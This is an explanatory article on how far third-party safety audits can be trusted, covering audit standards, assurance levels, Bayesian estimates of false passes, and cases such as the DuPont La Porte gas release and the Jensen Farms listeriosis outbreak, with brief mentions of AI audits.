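# How far third-party safety audits can be trusted, in hazardous industries and for AI developers

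## What an audit certificate claims and how to measure its reliability

In a third-party audit, a body other than the organisation or its customer checks the organisation, or one of its products or processes, against written requirements. If the auditor finds that the requirements are met, it signs a statement saying so, often a certificate. Refineries, chemical plants, food producers and many other businesses undergo such audits, and regulators, buyers and insurers rely on the results because they cannot inspect every site themselves. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have also begun to undergo outside examinations.

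Some plants have had fatal accidents after passing an outside audit. How far a certificate can be trusted depends on exactly what the auditor vouched for and how often auditors pass organisations they should have failed.

### Who examines whom

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly and confirmed as current in 2025. An audit is a process of obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far that thing fulfils specified requirements. Those requirements are the audit's criteria, the organisation under examination is the auditee, and meeting the criteria is conformance. A plant can conform to every written requirement and still be dangerous if the requirements leave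 out the danger.

A first-party audit is one that a company carries out on itself, or that a consultant carries out on the company's behalf and under its control. A second-party audit is done by someone with a user's interest in the result, typically a purchaser checking a supplier. ISO/IEC also puts in this category regulators who apply laws on products and services to protect consumers and the public, so an inspection by such a regulator is not strictly a third-party audit. A third-party auditor has no user's interest in the result and is independent of whoever provides what is being audited.

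Independence here means only freedom from another's control or authority. Impartiality is a separate term, which ISO/IEC explains as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. The difference matters under the common auditee-pays model, in which the auditee chooses and pays its own auditor. As a customer, the auditee does not control the auditor, so the auditor can meet the definition of independence and still have a financial reason to please the auditee.

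An auditor who finds that the criteria have been met issues a signed statement saying so, called an attestation. An attestation is called a declaration if a company makes it about itself, and certification if a third party makes it. A certification body is an organisation that audits others and issues certificates. Accreditation is an attestation by an accreditation body that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. An accreditation body's authority can come from government, contracts or market acceptance alone. The international association of accreditation bodies for certification was the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). According to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*, it merged in 2026 with its counterpart for laboratories to form the Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

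The words "accredited certification" on a certificate mean that a certification body has checked the plant and an accreditation body has checked the certification body. The accreditation body has not examined the plant.

### The general standards for auditors

Three general standards govern much of this work. ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment* (2015), requires bodies that certify management systems to be competent, consistent and impartial. A management system is the set of policies, procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to run some part of its affairs, such as quality, environmental protection or information security. ISO/IEC 17065, *Conformity assessment* (2012), sets the same three requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The third standard, ISAE 3000, comes from the accounting profession. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards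 Board's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2013) requires an auditor to gather sufficient appropriate evidence against suitable criteria and give a written conclusion with a stated level of assurance. It can be used for anything from a sustainability report to a claim of compliance with a law.

According to ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the requirements, is effectively implemented, and can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". This is a substantial claim, but it is about the management system, which is judged partly against goals the organisation set for itself. IAF and ISO's *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, on the standard for food-safety management, warns that a certificate does not mean that the company will never have to recall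 a product, that anyone has certified the products themselves, or that the certification body has verified full compliance with the law.

Product certificates also vary in how much testing they involve. Under ISO/IEC 17065, one scheme may include tests of samples from the production line and from shops, year after year, while another consists of a single test of the product type. According to the standard's introduction, its requirements may need expanding where health and safety are at stake, so an auditor's conformance with the general standard may well not be enough in a hazardous industry.

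### How an audit runs

An audit needs criteria written in advance. They may come from a law, a standard from a recognised body of experts, an industry group that drafted them privately, or a company that commissioned them for that particular audit. The IAASB asks that criteria be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. For safety, completeness is the hardest of these to meet, because the criteria must not omit factors that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the report's readers. Criteria are reliable if different auditors applying them in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results. The choice of criteria can decide the outcome. In the IAASB's example, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by counting complaints resolved and another by counting repeat purchases, and the two could reach different answers about the same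 firm.

The auditee's management, a legislature or the people who will use the report may appoint the auditor. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the client must pay the certification body's fees and give it access to the certified products for later checks. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may accept an engagement only if it has no reason to doubt its own independence, has a competent team, and expects to obtain the evidence it needs. If the terms restrict the work so much that the auditor expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, it must decline the job as an assurance engagement unless a law compels it to accept.

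Auditors usually begin gathering evidence with an opening meeting at the site. They read documents, interview staff, watch work in progress, inspect equipment, and repeat some calculations or procedures themselves. The client may appoint a guide to assist them. They rarely look at everything, and take samples where a company has many sites or thousands of records. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor also asks the auditee to state in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it is aware of, which is useful but still relies on the auditee's word.

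Auditors of management systems sort the failures they find by severity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a major nonconformity affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can together amount to a major one. The certification body then reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify. An auditor working under ISAE 3000 can choose among four conclusions: clean, qualified ("except for" some matter), adverse, or a disclaimer, which means that the auditor could not obtain enough evidence to conclude anything.

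*Key lessons from incidents related to audits* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, recommends that managers respond to the auditor's report with an action plan, track each action and verify that it meets the intent of the recommendation. The certification body repeats some of its checks at intervals, a practice called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate. None of this follow-up is automatic. *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits* (Gyenes, 2021) describes a refinery where internal and outside auditors reported critical problems to management for years, but nobody followed up. An explosion there in March 2005 killed fifteen people.

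### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two clean reports against the same criteria can rest on very different amounts of work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states its opinion positively, for instance that a plant tested its pressure-relief valves, in all material respects, as the standard requires. For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a greater risk and says only that nothing has come to its attention that causes it to believe the plant failed to do so.

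Limited assurance is worded negatively because it rests on less evidence. The auditor may examine fewer items, rely more on asking the staff, and do little or no testing of whether the auditee's internal controls work. Limited assurance can range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable assurance, so the auditor must summarise the work done and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. An auditor who cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason.

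Even reasonable assurance leaves some uncertainty, because the auditor tests only a selection of items, uses judgment, and works with evidence that is usually persuasive rather than conclusive. A higher level of assurance also doesn't make up for bad criteria, and the IAASB treats criteria that are unsuitable for a limited assurance engagement as unsuitable for a reasonable assurance engagement too.

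### Two ways a clean report misleads

Suppose a standard requires a yearly test of every relief valve, and a plant has skipped a tenth of the tests. The auditor samples twenty records, happens to pick complete ones, and passes the plant. This is a false pass, meaning a clean report on an auditee that does not meet the criteria. The result would be the same for the certificate's reader if the auditor had seen the gap and left it out of the report.

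Suppose the plant tested every valve on time, but the valves are too small for the reaction they protect against, and no audit criterion covers their size. The auditor's report is correct, but the plant is still dangerous. The IChemE Safety Centre describes a similar real case. In 2007 an external audit of a chemical plant found its toxic-gas detection system in conformance because the system existed, without evaluating whether it could warn workers in time. A gas release at the plant in 2014 killed four people.

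False passes and criteria that omit a hazard both lead to false assurance, meaning confidence in safety that a report creates but its evidence does not support. More sampling, better auditors or having someone else pay the auditor may reduce false passes, but these measures do little about hazards that the criteria omit.

### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

The reliability of a certificate has a natural measure: the chance that a plant has a serious defect, given that it has passed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives this chance from three quantities. They are the share of plants with a serious defect before any audit, the share of sound plants that pass, and the share of defective plants that pass:

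P(defect | pass) = P(pass | defect) × P(defect) ÷ [P(pass | defect) × P(defect) + P(pass | sound) × P(sound)]

In this invented example, 200 of 1,000 plants have a serious defect. The audit passes 95% of the 800 sound plants, or 760, and 60% of the 200 defective ones, or 120. About 14% of the 880 certified plants are therefore defective, compared with 20% of all the plants, so a certificate is only weak evidence that a plant is sound.

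If the audit passed only 10% of the defective plants, 20 of the 780 certified plants would be defective, or about 2.6%. The table varies only the share of defective plants that pass.

| Share of defective plants that pass | Defective plants among those certified | Chance of a defect after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 190 of 950 | 20% |
| 60% | 120 of 880 | 13.6% |
| 30% | 60 of 820 | 7.3% |
| 10% | 20 of 780 | 2.6% |
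| 1% | 2 of 762 | 0.3% |

In the top row, defective plants pass as often as sound ones, so the certificate carries no information. How informative a certificate is depends on the ratio between the two pass rates. If an auditor became stricter with every plant, passing 80% of sound plants and 50% of defective ones, many more plants would fail, but 13.5% of the certified plants would be defective, practically the same as before. The chance that a certified plant is defective also depends on how common serious defects are before the audit. In an industry where half the plants had one, about 39% of those that passed the original audit would be defective.

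The 60% in the example can also include either kind of misleading report. If half of the serious defects lie outside the criteria, plants with those defects pass as often as sound ones, at 95%. If the auditor also passes 25% of the plants whose defects the criteria cover, the average is 60%. An auditor who never missed a defect covered by the criteria would reduce the chance of a defect after a pass from 13.6% to only about 11%. Any further improvement would have to come from better criteria.

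A second pass from an auditor with the same rates would lower the chance to about 9% if the two auditors' mistakes were unrelated. If both used the same checklist and had the same blind spots, the second pass could add nothing. The chemical plant with the gas detectors had one third-party audit and six self-audits between 2007 and the fatal release, and Gyenes reports that none of them identified or effectively corrected the plant's serious, long-standing deficiencies. One accident cannot establish a rate, but shared blind spots seem a likelier explanation than bad luck for seven audits with that result.

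Certificates do not state how often defective plants pass, and a reader cannot work it out from the overall pass rate. In the first example, 88% of all plants passed. The pass rate would also be 88% if only about 8% of plants were defective and the audit passed just 10% of those, but then fewer than 1% of certified plants would have a serious defect.

In accounting, the IAASB separates the risk that a material error exists before the audit from detection risk, the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it. This roughly matches the split in the calculation above. But the IAASB treats weighing these risks as a matter of professional judgment rather than precise measurement, and holds that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified. That is reasonable for a single audit, because an auditor cannot count the defects it has overlooked. Across many audits, however, the error rate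 can be estimated with back-checks, in which someone else re-examines a random sample of the plants that passed and counts how many should have failed. Researchers did this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Without such a count, a stated assurance level, including the graded levels now proposed for AI audits, describes the work behind a report but not how often such reports are wrong.

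## Weak criteria: checking that a safeguard exists, not that it works

The gas detectors at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, passed an outside audit in 2007. On 15 November 2014 about 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, escaped from the plant's insecticide unit. Three operators and a shift supervisor died inside the building. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but does not enforce the law, examined the plant's audits as well as its equipment. Its findings can be used to compare what the auditors accepted with what the detectors could do.

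### The gas detectors at La Porte

The 2007 audit was part of Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme that the chemical industry created after several serious accidents in the 1980s, including the gas release at Bhopal, India. The American Chemistry Council (ACC), the industry's US trade association, requires its members to take part. Member companies originally audited themselves. After an explosion at a Mississippi plant in 2002, the CSB found significant differences between the company's self-audit report and the plant's condition, and the ACC began to require independent auditors.

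According to the CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), two outside auditors spent six days at La Porte, which had about 800 employees and contractors and three business units. They judged the site against the ACC's management-system specification. They passed the gas-detection system in the insecticide building because it existed, without checking whether it could warn anyone.

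In 2014 the plant's gas detection system could not be relied on to warn workers. The detectors alarmed at 25 parts per million, which is 50 times the ceiling that the government's occupational health institute recommends for workers and more than double the legal ceiling. Alarms appeared on a control board that was always staffed, but the plant relied on word of mouth to pass them on, and the building had no warning lights or sirens for a gas leak. Workers had grown used to the smell of the gas and investigated alarms without breathing protection. On the night of the accident the detectors went off, but nobody relayed the alarm to the workers in danger.

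The CSB discovered that the alarm setting was too high by comparing the plant's own records of equipment changes with published safety information. If the setting was the same in 2007, the auditors could have found the fault the same way, without special access or laboratory tests, but their criteria did not require them to look for it.

This was La Porte's only third-party Responsible Care audit, and the site's own employees carried out the six self-audits that followed. DuPont also had to audit its compliance with federal process-safety rules at least every three years. Those internal audits took 68 auditor-days between 2012 and 2014, compared with 12 for the outside audit, but they did not lead the company to find and correct the deficiencies that contributed to the accident either.

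More time alone evidently wasn't enough, although the criteria were only part of the problem. DuPont's auditors had identified the building's ventilation as a safety concern about five years before the accident, and management did not fix it. The alarm setting is a clearer case of weak criteria. DuPont's corporate standard for highly toxic materials let companies in the group set alarms above the legal exposure limit, so an internal auditor following it would have had no reason to object.

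It is less clear whether a better audit in 2007 would have saved the four workers. The CSB traced the release to badly designed piping for an incinerator that DuPont installed in 2011, so the 2007 auditors could not have seen it. The programme also allowed long gaps between audits. DuPont had more than 40 sites, and a company that size could keep its certification by having auditors visit its headquarters and eight sites every three years. Under DuPont's schedule, more than 14 years could pass between outside audits of the same site. A working alarm might have got people out of the building or stopped others from going in, but the amount of gas was very large. The case is strong evidence that the certificate did not establish that the detectors worked, but weaker evidence that a better criterion would have prevented the deaths.

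The ACC told the CSB that its management system is not meant to be a company's only safety programme, and it expects companies' internal audits to go into more detail. This describes the programme fairly, but the internal audits at La Porte had also missed the problem.

The ACC had also tried broader criteria in 2003, when it added its Guiding Principles to the specification that auditors used. The principles include a commitment to design and operate facilities safely. They overlapped with other requirements, and neither auditors nor companies could tell whether they called for anything extra. In 2008 the ACC replaced them with a shorter list of requirements that it considered auditable. The CSB wants auditors to look for violations of the principles again. But auditors need criteria more specific than a duty to operate safely, which doesn't help them decide whether a particular alarm passes,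 or a duty to have an alarm, which is easy to check but doesn't cover whether the alarm works.

British regulators reached a similar conclusion about the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, where an overfilled petrol tank led to a huge explosion in December 2005. The tank had an independent switch to stop the flow when the level rose too high, but the switch worked only if a padlock held its test lever in position. Nobody at the site had understood this, and the padlock was missing. In *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the regulators reported that audits at the depot had focused on whether systems were in place and had not tested whether they worked.

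### How a good score can hide a fatal fault

Another problem is that many audits end in a score, which a dangerous fault may lower only slightly or not at all. In 2011, cantaloupes from Jensen Farms in Colorado caused an outbreak of listeriosis, a bacterial infection, in 28 US states. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012) counted 146 people infected and 30 dead. In Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third-Party Food Safety Audits*, the food-safety consultant Roy Costa gives a later count of 33 deaths.

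An outside auditor had inspected the farm's packing shed on 25 July 2011, within days of the start of the harvest that caused the outbreak. This was more than five weeks before Colorado reported the first cases to federal officials. He spent about four hours there and gave it 96%, a "superior" rating. The major deficiencies he recorded were wood on the packing tables, no hot water for washing hands, and doors left open to pests. He also marked the shed down for misplaced stickers on its pest traps.

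He wrote on the front page of his report that the farm put no anti-microbial solution in the water used to wash the melons, but he deducted no points for it. A year earlier, when the farm still used chlorine, the shed had scored 95%. The farm had since also installed equipment previously used by a potato business.

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 39 samples in the shed on 10 September, and 13 contained *Listeria*. According to the FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011), dirt and residue were still visible on washing and drying equipment after the firm had taken it apart, cleaned it and sanitised it. Water had pooled on a floor that was difficult to clean.

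The auditor worked for a subcontractor of Primus Labs, one of the largest food-safety auditing companies. The subcontractor's president told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that, under Primus policy, auditors deducted points only for violations of FDA regulations. The FDA had issued guidance for cantaloupe processing but no specific regulations, and he said that "guidelines are opinions" while "regulations are law". The president of Primus said that the company's audits compared clients with baseline industry standards, and that Primus had neither the role nor the expertise to push clients towards best practice.

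If this account is right, the auditor assessed the wash water as he was supposed to, and the criteria were at fault. But weak criteria may not explain the whole score. Costa reports that the FDA also criticised the auditor for missing many of the violations its own inspectors later found, while the audit firm defended him. The shed may therefore have been a case of both weak criteria and a false pass.

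The importance of the missing chlorine is also disputed. FDA officials told the committee that the unchlorinated water and the new equipment were two probable causes of the contamination. But the FDA left the lack of chlorine out of its published list of the most likely factors, and Costa argues that chlorine does little against *Listeria* that has already attached to fruit. The equipment is better evidence against the audit, because Primus's standard was interpreted as making bacterial testing of equipment optional, and Costa thinks only a positive test would have alerted the farm.

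A rough calculation supports him. A third of the FDA's samples were positive. If a third of the possible sampling points had been contaminated in July, an auditor taking three random swabs would have had a 70% chance of at least one positive result, and an auditor taking ten would have had a 98% chance. The contamination may have been less widespread in July, because the equipment was new to the shed. Even so, a few swabs would have given the farm better evidence about its equipment than the 96% score did.

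Primus failed a client that scored below 80% or had a single "egregious" violation. In each year from 2008 to 2010, clients passed between 97.5% and 98.7% of its audits. A high pass rate does not prove that an audit is weak, but it can result from how the audit adds up points. For example, Food Safety News reports that a firm in a produce audit loses 10 out of more than 1,000 points if it fails to check properly that its recirculated wash water is clean.

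An invented checklist has 25 items worth four points each and a pass mark of 80. One item requires the equipment that touches the food to be free of dangerous bacteria, and failing it can kill people. The other 24 cover records, signs, doors and similar matters. A plant that fails only the bacteria item scores 96 and passes. Another plant has clean equipment but fails six of the other items, so it scores 76 and fails. A buyer who relied on the scores would choose the plant with the contaminated equipment.

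A plant can fail five items and still pass, so the lethal fault changes the result only for a plant with exactly five other failures. If each of the 24 other items had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the rest, about 97% of plants without the lethal fault would pass, and so would about 91% of plants with it. If one plant in five had the fault before the audit, 19% of the plants that passed would still have it, even though the auditor had recorded every fault correctly.

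Giving the lethal item more points would help only if it were worth more than 20, the most a plant can lose and still pass. It is simpler to require plants to pass that item, whatever their total score. Primus's rule on egregious violations worked this way, but it did not cover the wash water because the criteria did not treat unsanitised water as a violation.

Most food audits follow standard industry practice rather than best practice. In 2012 the trade journalist Michael Garry quoted the industry writer Jim Prevor, who asked whether it would be acceptable to fail 80% of the country's facilities by raising the standard everywhere. It probably wouldn't be, and buyers would likely look for a more lenient auditor. That is a reason not to demand best practice on every item, but an auditor can accept ordinary practice on doors and stickers and still refuse to pass a plant with contaminated equipment.

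Like Jensen Farms, the Peanut Corporation of America received a high audit score, a "superior" rating for its plants from the auditing company AIB International in 2008. Investigators later found that the plants were unsanitary and linked to at least nine deaths. A spokesman said that AIB's approach had been to check documents, make sure that programmes were in place, and check equipment at one point in time.

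### Whether certified sites are safer

We cannot use cases that became known because people died to estimate how often audits miss serious hazards. We also cannot use them to determine whether certified sites are safer on average, which could be true even if some certificates are badly wrong.

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, collected statements from 44 major accident reports about what audits could have done differently and sorted them into nine kinds of failure. In some reports, auditors had misjudged how serious a threat was or had not prompted timely action on a known problem. In others, there was confusion about the audit's purpose. La Porte and Jensen Farms resemble another group, in which auditors concentrated on paperwork instead of operations, or missed threats while praising the company's performance.

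All 44 reports concern accidents, so the study had no comparison with audits at sites where nothing went wrong. The evidence also consists of investigators' opinions, formed with hindsight, about what a better audit would have achieved. It can be used to identify ways audits fail, but not to estimate how often they do.

*Audit masquerade*, by the same three researchers, analysed 327 corrective actions that followed audits and found only a weak link to physical improvements in safety. A company can close an audit finding by rewriting a procedure, for instance, without changing the machine. A list of completed actions is therefore poor evidence that a hazard has become smaller, although the actions may still be useful because better procedures can also make work safer. *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, by Rae and Alexander, uses the term "probative blindness" for safety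 activities that provide assurance where none is warranted.

Research on workplace injuries is more encouraging. OHSAS 18001 was a widely used standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. Like Responsible Care, it required companies to have certain processes and procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate. If auditing these processes and procedures were worthless, certified workplaces should have been no safer than others.

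Workplaces with certified safety management systems were safer, according to *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024). The researchers combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with government injury data on individual US workplaces. They estimated that certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or restrict their duties by 24%.

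Simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces could not have shown this, because careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. The researchers found that the standard did attract workplaces that already had fewer cases than comparable ones. To separate this selection effect from the effect of certification, they matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had looked about equally likely to become certified, and compared how the two groups changed over time. In an invented example, cases fall from 50 to 45 in the matched uncertified workplaces and from 50 to 36 in the certified ones. If the certified group had followed the same trend as the uncertified group, it would have had 45 cases, so the estimated reduction is 20%.

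This design removes stable differences between the groups, but it cannot rule out the effects of everything else that changes at the same time as certification. For example, a firm might hire a capable safety manager who obtains the certificate and also replaces the dangerous machines. The estimated effect of certification would then include some of the effect of the manager's other work. The study is good evidence, but it cannot be conclusive because the firms chose to be certified. BSI, a company that sells certification, describes the result as conclusive proof and puts the sample at roughly 300 certified establishments.

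Other research partly supports this. Lo, Pagell and colleagues studied 211 listed US manufacturers in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (2014) and found that safety performance improved after certification. The gains were larger in firms with complex, tightly linked operations, where a management system presumably has more to coordinate. Results from outside the United States are less consistent. In Spain, certification has been more common in industries with worse accident rates, so selection can also make certified firms look more dangerous than they are.

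A buyer who wants a safer supplier benefits from certification whether it makes suppliers safer or safer suppliers seek it. A regulator who makes certification compulsory can count only on it making firms safer, because once every firm has a certificate, it no longer distinguishes the careful firms from the rest.

The injuries in these studies also differ from the accidents at La Porte and Buncefield. Viswanathan and colleagues counted injury and illness cases, which are common enough to compare across a few hundred workplaces. Disasters are too rare for that. If one site in a thousand had a major accident each year, 300 sites would have about three over ten years. A 20% reduction would lower the expected number to 2.4, and no study of that size could detect the difference.

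Low injury rates may not mean that major hazards are under control. DuPont had worked for more than a decade on a safety-culture programme designed to lower its recordable injury rate, and in 2013 the US National Safety Council gave it an award for excellence in health and safety. Yet in the roughly five years ending with the La Porte accident in 2014, it had fatal process accidents at three sites. A site can have good habits for preventing falls and cuts while a gas alarm is set far too high. Injuries can therefore decline on average even when the check on a particular safeguard is worthless, so a reader who cares about that safeguard needs to know what the auditor did to test it.

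### What makes a criterion testable

To expose a broken safeguard, a criterion has to name the hazard, state how well the safeguard must perform against it, and require a test. The table applies this to the three cases, using invented wording.

| Safeguard | Criterion that existence satisfies | Testable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic-gas alarm | The site has a system for detecting leaks. | An alarm warns everyone in the building before methyl mercaptan reaches the legal ceiling. The auditor applies test gas to a detector and checks the alarm where people work. |
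| Melon-packing equipment | The site has a cleaning programme. | Surfaces that touch fruit carry no *Listeria* after cleaning. A laboratory tests swabs from places the auditor chooses. |
| High-level switch on a fuel tank | The tank has an independent switch. | The switch stops the flow before the tank overflows. The auditor watches a test and confirms that the switch is back in its working position afterwards. |

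Even a careful test can mislead if its criteria leave out a hazard. DuPont designed the ventilation in the La Porte building to keep flammable gas below a quarter of the concentration at which it could explode, but did not consider that the gas was also poisonous. An auditor could have measured the airflow and confirmed that it met the design without learning whether the air was safe to breathe. Neither of the two rooftop fans was working on the night of the accident.

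The threshold matters just as much. The detectors at La Porte would have passed a test that only checked whether they responded to gas, because they responded at 25 parts per million. The CSB recommends that auditors check whether safety systems function as the company intended. This would be an improvement, but a company's own standard can be too lax, as DuPont's was on alarm settings, so the threshold should come from outside the company where a recognised limit exists. Without a threshold, readers have to judge for themselves whether a measurement is acceptable, which is also a weakness of New York City's bias audits of hiring software.

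Testing takes time and requires an auditor who knows how to do it. A Responsible Care audit usually costs $6,000 to $10,000, or about $2,000 a day, according to a 2015 ACC document, which is too little to test every safeguard at a large chemical plant. Auditors have to start with the few safeguards whose failure could kill people, and a plant should not pass the audit unless those safeguards work. Food buyers moved in this direction after the Jensen Farms outbreak. Many major retailers began testing melons for bacteria, and Primus Labs told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that buyers would start requiring auditors to take swabs inside food plants.

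Even a well-written criterion covers only the hazards its writers thought of. The 2011 outbreak was the first listeriosis outbreak linked to a whole fruit or vegetable, although the FDA had published draft guidance on melon safety two years earlier. Criteria can address this by requiring auditors to report any serious hazard they see outside the checklist, and by barring certification until someone has resolved it. The auditor at Jensen Farms recorded the untreated water, but under the rules he was following, it did not affect the result.

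## Auditors without the necessary competence

An auditor who tests a gas alarm or swabs packing equipment must also be able to recognise a bad result. ISO 19011, the international guidance on auditing management systems, defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. The US National Academies' *Role of the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement*, which discusses who should audit offshore oil and gas operators, applies this definition to safety audits.

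An auditor needs to know the rules the site must follow and have enough experience of similar operations to notice what is missing. Training in audit technique teaches them to choose samples, interview people and check one source of evidence against another. They also need enough time on site to use these skills in the dangerous parts of the plant. ISO 19011 also lists personal qualities, including tact and the fortitude to act responsibly even when this leads to confrontation.

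### Accountants in garment factories

Clothing and shoe brands have hired outside auditors since the early 1990s to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. According to the industrial hygienist Garrett Brown, financial accountants did these audits for the first ten years. In an opinion article, *Fatal flaws of foreign factory audits* (2013), Brown describes later inspectors as low-paid and lightly trained, with little time at each plant.

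The largest of these auditors was the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which did more than 6,000 factory audits in 1999. Dara O'Rourke, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had inspected over 100 factories in Asia himself. He accompanied PwC's auditors to garment factories in Shanghai and Seoul during a research project for five US universities. *Monitoring the Monitors* (O'Rourke, 2000) compares what he saw there with PwC's reports.

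The two PwC auditors in Seoul were young accountants. They spent five and a half hours at the factory, but only 30 minutes walking around it. They looked at fire safety, blocked aisles and the cleanliness of the toilets. They had no checklist for health and safety and no instruments, not even a tape measure to check the width of the exits. Their report did not mention that workers were removing stains with a cleaner that contained benzene, which causes cancer. O'Rourke found that PwC had also missed benzene at a factory in Indonesia.

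The auditors were no better on labour law. Employees in Seoul were working overtime on the day of the visit that the factory neither recorded nor paid for. PwC rated the factory's working hours "Acceptable", and its auditors suggested that managers pay a bonus instead of the overtime wages the law required. In Shanghai they advised managers on how to exceed the legal limits on overtime.

Their interviewing was also poor. The auditor in Shanghai read out the questions without looking up and spent seven to ten minutes on each worker. In Seoul an auditor skipped all the questions about freedom of association because the factory had no union, though such factories are where auditors most need to ask whether workers are free to form one.

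The PwC partner in charge accused O'Rourke of bias and of ignoring the many overtime and safety violations that PwC did find (Greenhouse, 2000, *M.I.T. Report Says Global Accounting Firm Overlooks Factory Abuses*). But he accepted that his inspectors might not have recognised the stain remover as a benzene product, because they were not trained industrial hygienists.

Three factories are too few to estimate how often PwC's auditors missed serious problems. But the firm had known for months that O'Rourke was coming, so it probably didn't send its weakest teams. He also toured the Shanghai and Seoul factories at the same time as the auditors, so managers cannot have hidden from the auditors what he saw on the factory floor. Lack of competence doesn't explain everything, because managers supplied most of the information and helped choose which workers the auditors interviewed, which would have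 made the job harder for experts too.

### How much training and experience matter

Larger studies of factory audits show how much the result depends on who does the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One of the world's largest auditors of working conditions carried out these audits between 2004 and 2009 and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit, covering child and forced labour, hours, wages, health and safety, and discipline.

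The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, could not explain the results. The company said it assigned auditors by language and availability, and made sure every team had a qualified lead auditor. If so, it was not systematically sending its best-trained people to the worst factories.

| Difference between audit teams | Difference in violations reported |
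|---|---|
| The best-trained member has taken one more course in auditing skills | 0.14 more |
| A member has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| All women instead of all men | 0.35 more (about 6%) |
| Men and women instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| A member has a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| More members have trained in a certification scheme | No significant difference |

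Seven extra courses in auditing skills therefore corresponded to about one more violation. Experience also increased the number, but with diminishing returns. In the researchers' model, if the longest-serving member has been with the company for T years, the expected number of violations is multiplied by exp(0.07T − 0.004T²). Going from one year to five raises the expected number by roughly 20%, and going from five to nine raises it by only about another 6%.

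Suppose one audit team has both men and women and is new to a factory. A second team is all male and includes someone who has audited the factory before, and its best-trained auditor has taken seven fewer courses than the first team's. Multiplying the estimates together implies that the first team would report over a quarter more violations than the second, even if nothing at the factory had changed. A buyer comparing two suppliers could easily mistake a difference between audit teams for a difference between factories.

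The data do not show why women or mixed teams reported more. Auditors told the researchers that most of the factories' workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors, while some male managers found it hard to be open with women. If this is the reason, a team's competence depends partly on whether people at the site will talk to its members, which the auditors' individual qualifications would not show.

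Well-trained auditors may also have reported more violations because they were stricter, rather than more accurate. Nobody independently established how many violations each factory had, so the study cannot rule this out. The content of the courses suggests otherwise, because they taught auditors how to interpret labour laws and detect manipulated payrolls. A more serious limitation is that the study counted an unmarked aisle the same as a blocked exit, so it cannot show whether training helps auditors find the hazards that kill people.

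Trained auditors may also help factories improve. *Improving Working Conditions in Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2020) tracked how violations changed from one audit to the next. In its working version, which covered 8,677 audits at 4,940 suppliers, violations fell by an average of 22%, from 7.2 to 5.6. The expected fall was 25% if the best-trained member of the earlier team had taken about 13 courses instead of the average of seven. But training made this difference only if the earlier audit had been announced, which the researchers attribute to suppliers learning more from an expert when the relationship is cooperative. The gain is small, though, and the violations auditors report can also fall because a factory has become better at hiding them.

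### A qualification rule for chemical plants

Regulators can set minimum qualifications for auditors. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised its Risk Management Program, which covers plants that handle dangerous chemicals. These plants must audit their compliance every three years. They could previously do this themselves, but under the revised rule a plant that has a reportable accident must use a third party for its next scheduled audit. The table follows the wording of 40 CFR 68.80, *Third-party audits*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

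| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| (a) Scope | A third party evaluates compliance with the EPA's accident-prevention requirements. |
| (b) Team | A qualified third-party auditor works alone or leads a team, which may include the plant's own staff. |
| (c)(1) Competence | The auditor knows the requirements, has experience of that type of plant, its processes and the relevant good engineering practice, and has training or certification in audit technique. |
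| (c)(2) Independence | The auditor acts impartially and gains nothing from the outcome except the audit fee. All third-party team members sign a conflict-of-interest statement and may not take a job with the owner for two years after the final report. |
| (c)(3) Procedures | The auditor has written policies for making sure that its personnel meet these requirements. |
| (d) Control | The third-party auditor manages the audit, assigns roles according to qualifications and prepares the report. |
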